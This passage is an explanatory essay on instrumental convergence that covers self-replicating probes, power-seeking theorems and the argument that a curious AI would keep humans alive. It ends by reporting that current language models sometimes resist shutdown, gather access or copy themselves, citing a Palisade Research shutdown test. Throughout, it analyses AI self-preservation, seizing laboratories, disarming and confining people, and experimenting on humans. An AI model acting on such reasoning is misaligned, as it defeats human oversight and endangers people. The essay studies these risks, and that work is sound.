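Software needs only a suitable computer to copy itself, and researchers have begun to test whether current models can do it. A system with the goal of exploring distant planets would have to copy its hardware too.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, copy itself. The machine carries instructions that describe everything in it except the instructions themselves. It follows them to build a second machine, then copies them without interpreting them and attaches the copy. This avoids the endless series of plans within plans that a machine would seem to need if it carried a complete plan of itself. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes a version that von Neumann designed on a grid of squares, with a body of 80 by 400 squares and a tail of instructions 150,000 squares long. Such a machine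 needs a supply of parts or materials, but Freitas still counts this as self-reproduction, since people also need food, water and air to reproduce.

Freitas then sketched a probe that could find its own materials. He adapted it from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed starship. The probe would have a mass of 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, and would reach Barnard's star in about 50 years. There it would land a 443-tonne "seed" on a moon of a planet like Jupiter. Over 500 years, the seed would grow into a 346,000-tonne factory, which would take another 500 years to build one new probe.

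Building the factory is an instrumental goal that would greatly speed up the seed's work. If the seed started on the new probe immediately, using only the machines it had brought, it would need 390,000 years to finish. Letting the factory grow for longer would speed up production even more. After 1,000 years of growth it could build three probes every two years, and after 1,500 it could use up the whole moon in 33 years. Freitas considered testing a probe in our own solar system first, but noted that this would mean cannibalising it.

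The seed also carries six backup memory stores with complete plans for the probe and factory. Three stay near the factory, where the computers read two at random and check the third if the two differ. Robots bury the other three on the far side of the moon. If each store has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in a given bit, the chance that a majority of three is wrong is about three in a million. But comparing the stores can't correct an error in the original plans, which every probe would inherit.

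Freitas's figures are rough extrapolations, and he presented the design to show that it was plausible, not as a blueprint. The idea was respectable enough that a NASA summer study the same year included a self-replicating lunar factory, which appears in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982).

Whether a self-reproducing probe is the best way to gain knowledge depends on how much there is to explore. In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) compared it with ordinary probes for a civilisation that wanted as much information as possible in a given time. They assumed that all the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that the home civilisation can build an ordinary one every ten years. A self-reproducing probe takes more than 500 years to produce each offspring. For programmes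 of up to about 1,000 stars, within roughly 100 light-years, ordinary probes that each visit a single star return more information. Ordinary probes that travel from star to star remain competitive in larger programmes, but beyond about a million stars self-reproducing probes return more information than these too.

If the civilisation cares about cost instead, and a self-reproducing probe costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, copying becomes worthwhile at about 100 stars. Valdes and Freitas also suggested "facultative reproducers", which would copy themselves only under certain conditions. Their results fit the general condition well, since copying is the better choice when the task is large, the horizon is long and the places are far apart. But their model leaves out drift and rivalry, so it probably makes copying look better than it is.

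### Why hasn't anyone filled the Galaxy?

If every probe makes one copy per generation and keeps working, the number of probes doubles each generation. After 37 doublings, one probe has become about 137 billion, which is more than the number of stars in the Galaxy by a common low estimate of 100 billion. At Freitas's thousand years per generation, this would take 37,000 years. Travel would take much longer, because the Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, and crossing it at a tenth of the speed of light takes a million years. Probes in the middle of the explored region would soon have no new stars nearby, so only those at the edge could keep expanding.

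Even so, the journey is short compared with the Galaxy's age of over ten billion years. Tipler, who thought that powerful systems would have no reason to compete with people for resources, estimated that filling the Galaxy would take 300 million years. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains that if even one civilisation had sent such probes, they would have reached every star by now. Nobody has found one here, so Tipler concluded that there are no other intelligent civilisations in the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Why Fill a Galaxy with Self-Reproducing Probes?* (2022) suggests that simple curiosity, without any desire for conquest, would be enough motive for a civilisation that lived long enough.

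The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a civilisation able to build such probes would be afraid to. The editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) identifies Sagan's concern with the "grey goo" scenario, in which replicating machines multiply out of control. Readers of *Physics Today* had raised similar objections to Tipler in 1982. According to a digest in *Science Frontiers*, some wrote that the machines would consume huge amounts of energy and material and might come to treat their makers as competitors, and that radiation in space could change their objectives. One added that man, a self-reproducing, energy-hungry machine with a tendency to explore, had already invaded the Earth.

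Tipler's argument needs only one reckless or confident civilisation, so Sagan and Newman's reply has to hold for all of them. A civilisation might also find a way to make the probes safe. The editorial describes a proposal by the engineer Alex Ellery to limit how many times a probe can replicate, modelled on the limit on how often human cells divide. If the line stopped after ten doublings, there would be 1,024 probes. The limit would also have to survive copying, because a probe that lost it would leave more descendants than the rest. Other researchers have argued that replicating probes would break down after some number of generations even without such a limit. *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (Ashworth, 2022) re-examines that claim. The absence of probes could mean that there are no builders, that the builders are cautious or that the machines don't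 work, so it is weak evidence about what a capable AI system would choose.

A system deciding whether to copy itself is in the same position as Sagan and Newman's builders, because it would be releasing agents as capable as itself that it might be unable to supervise or recall. Omohundro's premise that a system trusts its own commitment more than anyone else's therefore also counts against copying, since the system can expect to gain less from copies it trusts less to keep its goal.

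## Do most goals really lead to self-preservation and the pursuit of power?

The agents in the previous sections had final goals that someone had written down, which made it possible to work out their instrumental goals one by one. The instrumental convergence thesis also covers systems whose final goals nobody knows. Bostrom argues that certain things, such as survival and resources, would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He concludes from this that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

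### From useful to likely

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two halves and adds a stronger claim, which arguments about catastrophe depend on:

- Usefulness: survival, resources or power would raise the chance of achieving many different final goals.
- Pursuit: many different intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
- Catastrophic pursuit: these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

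An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow admits that being a billionaire might help with his aims, but says he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. If a new laboratory would raise a project's chance of success from 60% to 80%, and success is worth 100 points, having the laboratory is worth 20 points. Trying to get it makes sense only if the time, risk and damage to anything else the agent values add up to less than 20 points.

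Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would find these drawbacks trivial. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about the agent's desires. This objection seems right about side effects, since we can't infer from an agent's ability how much it minds them, but a more capable agent would need less time and fail less often whatever it wanted.

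Whether an action is useful for a goal depends on the alternative. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin considers an academic who has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes occasionally, and almost none if he never publishes. Publishing occasionally promotes his goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Similarly, the claim that seizing vast resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete unless it specifies what the system would do instead. Sharadin argues that adding this comparison undermines the claim. Bostrom's example of the pi calculator partly answers him because it includes a comparison. The system attacks humanity only when it expects to compute more digits by destroying people than by cooperating with them. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how often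 such situations would arise.

The researcher Joseph Carlsmith applies the thesis to power in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). By default, he suggests, sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents that plan in suitable ways will have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power. Thorstad sets out the larger argument as a series of premises about the years up to 2070:

1. People will become able to build powerful, goal-directed systems at an affordable price.
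2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Convergence directly supports the fourth premise. It also supports the third, because useful goals that power doesn't help achieve may be hard to find. But Gallow warns that "incentive" is ambiguous. It can mean that power would be useful to the agent, or that seeking power is the agent's best plan, and only the second meaning justifies predicting that the agent will seek power.

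### Counting goals

To prove something about the pursuit of power, a theorist has to work out what agents with unknown goals would do. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did this by counting goals.

Suppose a research robot can either let its operators switch it off for good or stay on and spend the rest of its existence at a volcano or on a glacier. Its final goal gives 10 points to one of these three outcomes, 5 to another and 0 to the last, so there are six possible goals. Two of them give shutdown the 10 points, and with either of those the robot lets its operators switch it off. With the other four, it stays on. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make the same count for Pac-Man, who can run into a ghost or survive to reach a cherry or an apple.

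| Outcomes the robot can choose from if it stays on | Possible goals | Goals that favour shutdown | Goals that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 18 |

If an agent can reach *n* outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down, shutdown is best for one goal in *n* + 1. Staying on is best more often because it leads to more of the outcomes, even though survival has no value of its own under any of these goals.

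The robot also has to be able to choose between those outcomes. Suppose that a coin toss sends it to the volcano or the glacier. The robot still prefers shutdown if shutdown is worth 10, and still prefers to stay on if shutdown is worth 0. But if shutdown is worth 5, the robot is indifferent, because the coin toss is worth the average of 10 and 0, which is also 5. Two goals now favour shutdown, two favour staying on and two are indifferent, so goals no longer tend to favour staying on, although the number of outcomes is the same.

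The theorem generalises the count to environments with any finite number of states. The agent collects a reward in each state it visits and discounts later rewards. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards, consider every way of shuffling them among the states, and treat each arrangement as a goal. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns the futures available after one action into a subset of those available after a second action. Suppose also that the agent can reach these futures only through those two actions. The second action is then optimal for at least as many of the goals as the first.

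For most shuffles, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward doesn't end up in a given final state if it can reach others. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state that leads nowhere else, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it as

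Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s*, *γ* is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible goals. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't influence the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. Having a choice between two states that the agent would then stay in forever has a power of 2/3, and a choice between three has 3/4, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

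### What the theorem assumes, and what the extension adds

The agent in the theorem plans perfectly and always knows which state it is in. Its goal is a set of rewards attached to states, and the theorem gives equal weight to every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues point out that this last assumption doesn't account for the fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also give an example of an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals. The theorem doesn't prove their conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

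Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of perfect planning and required only that a decision rule be "retargetable". Suppose that each setting of the rule that leads to death can be rearranged in *n* ways that lead to survival, and that no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. One of their examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A rule that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

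The condition even covers a program that picks outcomes at random. At the robot's fork, such a program would stay on two times out of three, although it has no goal. The extension shows that the count doesn't depend on good planning, but it also makes the count less informative about planners. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and so will eventually produce systems that seek power over people. They add that the reward used in training doesn't necessarily become the trained system's goal.

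### Are trained goals anything like shuffled ones?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) mainly objects that an agent maximises its own values, not shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's values, and adding blackmail and murder to the list makes most of the possible shuffles criminal. He is no more likely to rob her as a result, because his upbringing didn't pick his values by shuffling numbers. Thorstad calls the theorems' underlying assumption "designer neutrality". The theorems leave out the actions of designers, who are trying to avoid exactly the goals that the theorems count.

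The best reply is that training settles only some of a system's preferences, and the count still applies to the rest. Suppose training has taught the research robot to prefer the volcano to the glacier. Three of the six goals remain, and shutdown is best in only one. If training also teaches it to prefer shutdown to the glacier, two goals remain, and shutdown is best in one. The tendency to avoid shutdown is certain to disappear only when training covers the comparison between shutdown and the robot's favourite alternative. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar developed a formal version of this reply in 2023. According to Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argued that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is also purely theoretical, and it assumes that the system learns a goal and plans with it.

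Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong, as it did when a system that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he doubts that such errors would be large enough to matter. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but wouldn't need to disempower anyone. He also argues that modern language models understand instructions too well to make the cruder mistakes. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence of understanding, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do while pursuing a goal.

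His other objection is harder to answer. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten final states and the outside world has three, Dreamland contains the best outcome for ten goals in thirteen. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. If so, designers have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting ten sheep and counting eleven, but might care a great deal about the difference between a volcano and a glacier. That is surely true of most goals people would give a machine, but it is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and the purpose of counting goals was to avoid such assumptions.

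The theorem also doesn't show whether an agent's power would come at people's expense. An agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in Turner's sense, because it would want to be in a good position to save them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each happily go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

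### If goals really were random

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He asks whether the agent would choose a given act out of *n* with a probability above 1/*n*. He finds that it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, better reasoning, new technology or resources.

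A bias towards having more choices doesn't necessarily lead to power, because it can conflict with a bias against leaving things to chance. In an online discussion, Gallow explained that more plans begin by gaining power, which favours such plans, but that they also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

Tarsney defends part of the thesis on similar terms. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which a surviving agent could also get by doing nothing. The surviving agent has other lotteries to choose from as well, so survival can't reduce its expected utility and may increase it. An agent with random goals that must choose between survival and destruction is therefore more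 likely to choose survival. Tarsney acknowledges that this argument is somewhat idealised, because people may treat an idle machine differently from one they have switched off, and an agent usually has to give something up to survive.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what an agent with unknown goals would choose. For example, suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

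| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the option that protects it from that outcome, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the option that makes that outcome more likely. Neither option gives more power in general.

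Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no agent could do better with anything else. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of getting close to absolute power. It is much less useful in a world like today's, where even the most powerful agents have many rivals and seeking power is risky. He also notes that a weak tendency could still be serious, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

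Clark answers Gallow without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. If a goal requires a system to keep running for some time, then shutting it down earlier means it achieves less of that goal. Clark concedes that this argument shows the direction of the incentive to avoid shutdown but not its size, so it isn't enough to predict what the system will do.

### Would an agent keep its goal?

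The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow describes supports Bostrom. However, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent accepts a modification that makes it care only about chess. It has not neglected its research before the change, and afterwards it no longer has the goal of learning, so neglecting research isn't a failure by its own standards.

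The agent chooses whether to accept the modification while it still wants knowledge. If it expects to learn 100 bits with its present goal and 2 bits with the new one, accepting means a loss of 98 bits by its present standard. An agent that maximises expected utility over its whole future will therefore refuse. The argument from timing may be right about what rationality requires of agents in general, but it gives little reason to expect this kind of planner to give up its goal. An agent whose horizon ends before the loss occurs has no such reason to refuse.

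Even a far-sighted planner will sometimes change its goal on purpose. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one restores its original goal. It can't achieve anything without changing its goal, so it presses the left button.

### Where a goal of knowledge falls

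Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to a knowledge-seeking agent because it assumes that each state has a fixed reward, whereas a second visit to the volcano teaches the robot less than the first. One could treat every possible state of the robot's beliefs as a separate state, but then most ways of shuffling the rewards would no longer reward knowledge, and some would give the highest reward for having learned nothing.

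Clark's argument fits better, because learning takes time. Shutdown yields 0 bits of information, so a knowledge-seeking agent ranks it last if every other outcome offers something to learn. If staying on can lead to three outcomes, there are 24 ways to rank those outcomes and shutdown. Six of them put shutdown last, and all six favour staying on. Turner and colleagues mention a practical parallel in Atari games, where avoiding death helps an agent both finish the game and satisfy its curiosity. Knowledge is therefore one of the goals that give an agent the strongest reason to preserve itself, except when the agent has a short horizon or when a fatal experiment would teach it more than surviving would.

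Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent that values only knowledge has no such scruples and would be deterred only by lost time, risk or lost information. His objection is therefore weakest for the kind of agent that the formal theory describes. It is much stronger for a research system that learned from human writing and has many values besides curiosity.

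The argument that goals lead to seeking power applies less widely than the argument that they lead to self-preservation. An information-seeking agent has reason to seek options only if they lead to something it hasn't learned, and control only if it would speed up its learning.

How much risk an AI system would accept to gain control depends on how easily its goal can be satisfied. Suppose an agent with an open-ended goal expects to learn 100 bits by ordinary study, or 10,000 bits if it controlled every laboratory on Earth. If a failed attempt to seize the laboratories would leave it with nothing, the attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 1%. Now suppose a system has to answer a single question and already has a 99% chance of getting it right. Complete control could raise that chance by at most one percentage point, so the same gamble is worthwhile only if its chance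 of success is above 99%.

Gallow makes a similar point about an agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk. The goal of answering a single question with a clear answer is similar, but it still gives a system some reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose the answer loses half its value with each day of delay, and there is a 20% chance that the operators will switch the system off before it finishes. The system would then accept a delay of nearly eight hours to prevent this, since a delay of that length also reduces the answer's value by 20%. Once it has delivered the answer, it has no reason to resist shutdown, unless its designers also reward it for becoming more certain.

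An agent that wants to learn everything can also be easy to satisfy if there isn't much for it to learn. With a hundred equally plausible hypotheses, for example, it can gain only about 6.6 bits in total. If it expects to gain 6 of them by ordinary study, it would gamble everything on gaining control only if its chance of success were above about 90%.

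## Would a curious AI have reason to keep humans alive?

An AI that valued only knowledge would have no scruples about harming people, but it might want to keep them alive because it could learn from them. Elon Musk made this argument in July 2023, when he was launching the AI company xAI and planned to make its models "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. He expected such an AI to favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). A second Fortune article (2023) reports his view that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

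Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped define the "curiosity value" of an action in 2011, has predicted that AIs will be very interested in humans and won't really rule them. The prediction is the headline of The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). His own essay from that year, Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), is less comforting. In it, he expects some AIs to stay fascinated with life at least until they fully understand it, and most to care more about the opportunities in space. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber* (2018), he added that AIs will eventually learn most from other AIs. According to an undated podcast summary by VoiceRank, he goes further and expects AI scientists to want to protect life. He does not seem to have revisited the claim in 2026.

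Musk has returned to this idea several times. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. He argued that the same mission implies self-preservation ("You can't understand the universe if you don't exist") and spreading intelligence. Omohundro and Bostrom list such goals as reasons for concern, but Musk counts them as benefits. He also said that humans would not control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that his predictions were only probabilities.

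He repeated the argument in an interview that aired in October. According to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that a curious system would naturally value human civilisation as a product of evolution. In 凤凰网's more cautious report of the same interview, *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), Musk said only that such an AI might prefer to see humans continue. In a December interview, which 虎嗅网 also published as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he suggested that AI could instead aim to maximise the total freedom of action of all people.

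For curiosity alone to keep people safe, five things have to be true:

1. Training can produce a system that is curious in the intended way.
2. People are a rich source of information for it.
3. They remain one.
4. Studying them requires keeping them alive and free.
5. No other use of the same resources would teach the system more.

### Can training make a system curious?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact goal, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite xAI's own model, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations in 2025 after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported. This shows how little control xAI had over what Grok said, but it is weaker evidence about curiosity because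 the instruction was not an attempt to make Grok curious.

Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) describes how training an AI to be curious could fail even if it seemed to work. Suppose xAI rewards every action that looks curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test. But its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it would then know everything about what was left.

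Information gain, as Orseau and colleagues define it, does not reward an AI for destroying things to make the future easier to predict. Suppose the AI has four equally plausible hypotheses about how a city will develop. Watching the city until it knows which is true yields 2 bits. Destroying the city yields nothing, since all four hypotheses predict the same rubble. But an AI that aimed to minimize its uncertainty about the city's future could achieve this either way, and destruction is quicker. Zvi Mowshowitz raises the same problem in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk expects a curious AI to try to find out where humanity will go, and Mowshowitz points out that this is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

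The system might also seek knowledge only as a means to other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the most likely outcome for a superintelligence in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It. Such a system would always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but it would investigate a discoloured patch of soil only if doing so took little effort. In their example, an AI that wants tasty cheesecake spends a million years and an entire galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once it expects only tiny improvements, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found. An AI with this kind of curiosity would study people only while the results might improve its plans.

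They add that even an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation of what is useful to know. An AI that valued only discovery would refuse to do this, like the earlier agent that turns down a modification to care only about chess. But the replacement makes sense for a system that also has other goals and finds that its curiosity interferes with them.

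### How long would people stay interesting?

People are initially a rich source of information. A commenter on the forum post *Curiosity as a Solution to AGI Alignment* gave a better reason than Musk did for a curious AI to keep humans alive. The commenter argued that an AI trying to learn as fast as possible would tend to avoid destroying complex systems that it has trouble predicting, and that life fits that description better than lifeless matter. The commenter assumed that the AI would not feed itself false rewards.

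Alexander objects that a curious AI would lose interest in thriving humans. He draws an analogy to scientists, who have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

An AI could lose interest in people well before it had learned everything about them. Suppose it can learn 1,000 bits from people in total, and each year it learns a tenth of what is left. It gains 100 bits in the first year, 90 in the second and fewer than 19 in the seventeenth. If it could gain 20 bits a year indefinitely by using people's land and energy for something else, it would switch after 16 years, with about 185 bits still to learn from people.

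One answer is that people keep inventing things, founding cities and having children, so there is always something new to observe. Whether this gives the AI new information depends on its hypotheses, as it did for the agents in the maze. If the AI only wants to know the general laws of human behaviour and has already learned them, watching another generation is like tossing a coin whose bias it already knows. But every birth adds something to learn if the AI treats each person's character as a separate question. The designers' choice of hypotheses, more than curiosity itself, would therefore keep people interesting to the AI.

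Even then, the AI would have no particular loyalty to humans. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, the AI might find sentient lizard-people more interesting and replace us with them.

### What would studying people involve?

Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and experiment on them.

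The formula for information gain supports this worry. Suppose an AI considers two hypotheses equally plausible: hunger makes people more cooperative, or it makes them less cooperative. Both predict the same behaviour in a well-fed city, so the AI would gain 0 bits by watching one. It could gain 1 bit by starving half the city. By watching people live freely, the AI learns only about the situations they choose, and they avoid many of those from which it would learn most.

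When an experiment destroys its subject, a curious AI loses whatever it could still have learned from that subject. This gives it much more reason to spare the last members of a species than to spare any one individual among many. Suppose the first person the AI dissects yields 1,000 bits, and each further person yields 1% less than the one before. The first thousand people then yield nearly 100,000 bits, and the other eight billion could add only about 4 more, so the AI would lose very little information by killing almost everyone.

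These invented figures assume an AI that studies people as separate specimens. A thousand people can't sustain a stock market, a world religion or thousands of languages, so an AI curious about societies would need many more people. Alexander answers that the AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulate the rest.

A real AI has limited computing power, so it would learn a lot from simulations of people, whereas an ideal information-seeker would learn nothing from them, just as it would learn nothing from the digits of pi. The real AI would still have to check its simulations against living people, which is a reason to keep some alive, though perhaps only a small sample.

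Patel raised the problem of freedom with Musk, pointing out that humans are also trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set aside protected areas for them. But those reserves exist partly because many people think chimpanzees matter for their own sake, not only because people are curious about them. Curiosity has also led researchers to keep chimpanzees in laboratories.

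### Could the same resources teach it more?

Nearly everybody would agree with Musk that Earth, with humans on it, is more interesting than the bare rock of Mars. But a system that maximises what it learns compares humanity with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. Patel objected that people are less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would yield only slightly more robots, all identical, and would lose the information that people carry. Mowshowitz asks why an AI that cared about variety wouldn't build varied robots.

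Musk's reply works better for an AI that has already spread through space. According to Schmidhuber's essay, Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If an AI could learn a billion bits a day by using all of the Sun's light, taking the biosphere's share would add less than 1 bit a day. People would be worth keeping alive if they taught the AI more than that.

An AI still confined to Earth would face a different choice. Suppose it learns 100 bits a day with a tenth of the world's electricity, and people use the rest. Taking it all would add 900 bits a day, so the AI would learn more by leaving people their electricity only if they taught it more than 900 bits a day. People might also switch it off. If it expected to learn a million bits over its lifetime, a 1% risk of an early shutdown would reduce that total by up to 10,000 bits on average. It could remove that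 risk by disarming and confining people, and it could still study them.

An AI may also be able to get information from sources that take far fewer resources than people. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "superstimulus", something that people would find very boring but that satisfies the definition extremely well. His example is random noise, which is more complex than humans by some measures. Defining curiosity as information gain rules out noise, but this definition has a superstimulus of its own. Suppose a machine makes bent coins, each with a bias equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the AI treats each coin's bias as a separate question, the first toss of a new coin yields about 0.28 bits. A machine that made and tossed a million coins a second would provide about 280,000 bits a second for as long as it ran.

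A designer who makes every person a separate question, so that people never stop being interesting to the AI, has to explain why every coin isn't a separate question too. The obvious solution is to give questions about people more weight. But then people are safer because the designer cares about them, and Musk hoped to avoid having to program that care into the AI.

In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber says that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another, but that people don't kill ants just for being less smart. This reassurance depends on the AIs having no use for the places where humans live, rather than on humans being interesting. People do destroy ants' nests when they build roads.

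### Working as designed and being safe

Ring and Orseau studied whether an agent would deceive itself instead of doing its task. Their conclusion that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited for general intelligence therefore doesn't support Musk's argument that a curious AI would keep humans alive. A knowledge-seeking AI that starved half a city and recorded the results accurately would still be working as designed.

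Musk's emphasis on truth has the same limitation. Patel pointed out that physicists in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany made real discoveries, so rigor in physics doesn't make someone safe to trust with power. Musk answered that scientists who can't escape a system will do physics within it, which supports Patel's point. Musk also argued that false beliefs about physics fail in practice, because a badly designed rocket will blow up. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still mislead people about what it had done.

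Musk's main defence in February was that trying to make an AI curious is better than not trying. Alexander instead compares a curious AI with one that follows orders. If Musk ordered an obedient AI to be curious and it began vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop, but an AI whose only final goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey. Alexander admits that developers can't yet reliably train an AI to follow orders either, but they can practise on the systems that people use for everyday work.

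In 2023, Musk had two reasons for preferring curiosity to an explicit morality. One was the "Waluigi effect", the idea that teaching an AI to be good also makes it easy to turn the AI into the opposite. Alexander doubts the effect is common and notes that, if it were, a curious AI could just as easily turn into one that preferred moon dust to cities. Musk's other reason was that somebody would have to decide whose morality to program. Alexander replies that Musk is still deciding what the AI should want, but in a way he can't reverse.

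The objective Musk suggested in December 2026 would protect people even after they stopped being interesting, because it values their freedom directly. But the freedoms of eight billion people often conflict, and someone would have to make a moral choice here too about how to add them up.

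## Do current AI systems pursue these goals unasked?

Current AI systems sometimes resist shutdown, gather access and information, or make extra copies of themselves without being told to. Some models do so much more often than others, and rewording an instruction can change a model's behaviour from nearly always doing so to almost never. The evidence comes from tests and incidents involving language models with ordinary tasks, such as solving maths problems or finding flaws in software. None had knowledge as its final goal, so these cases show how an ordinary task can lead to instrumental goals, but they are only indirect evidence of what a knowledge-seeking system would do.

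### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

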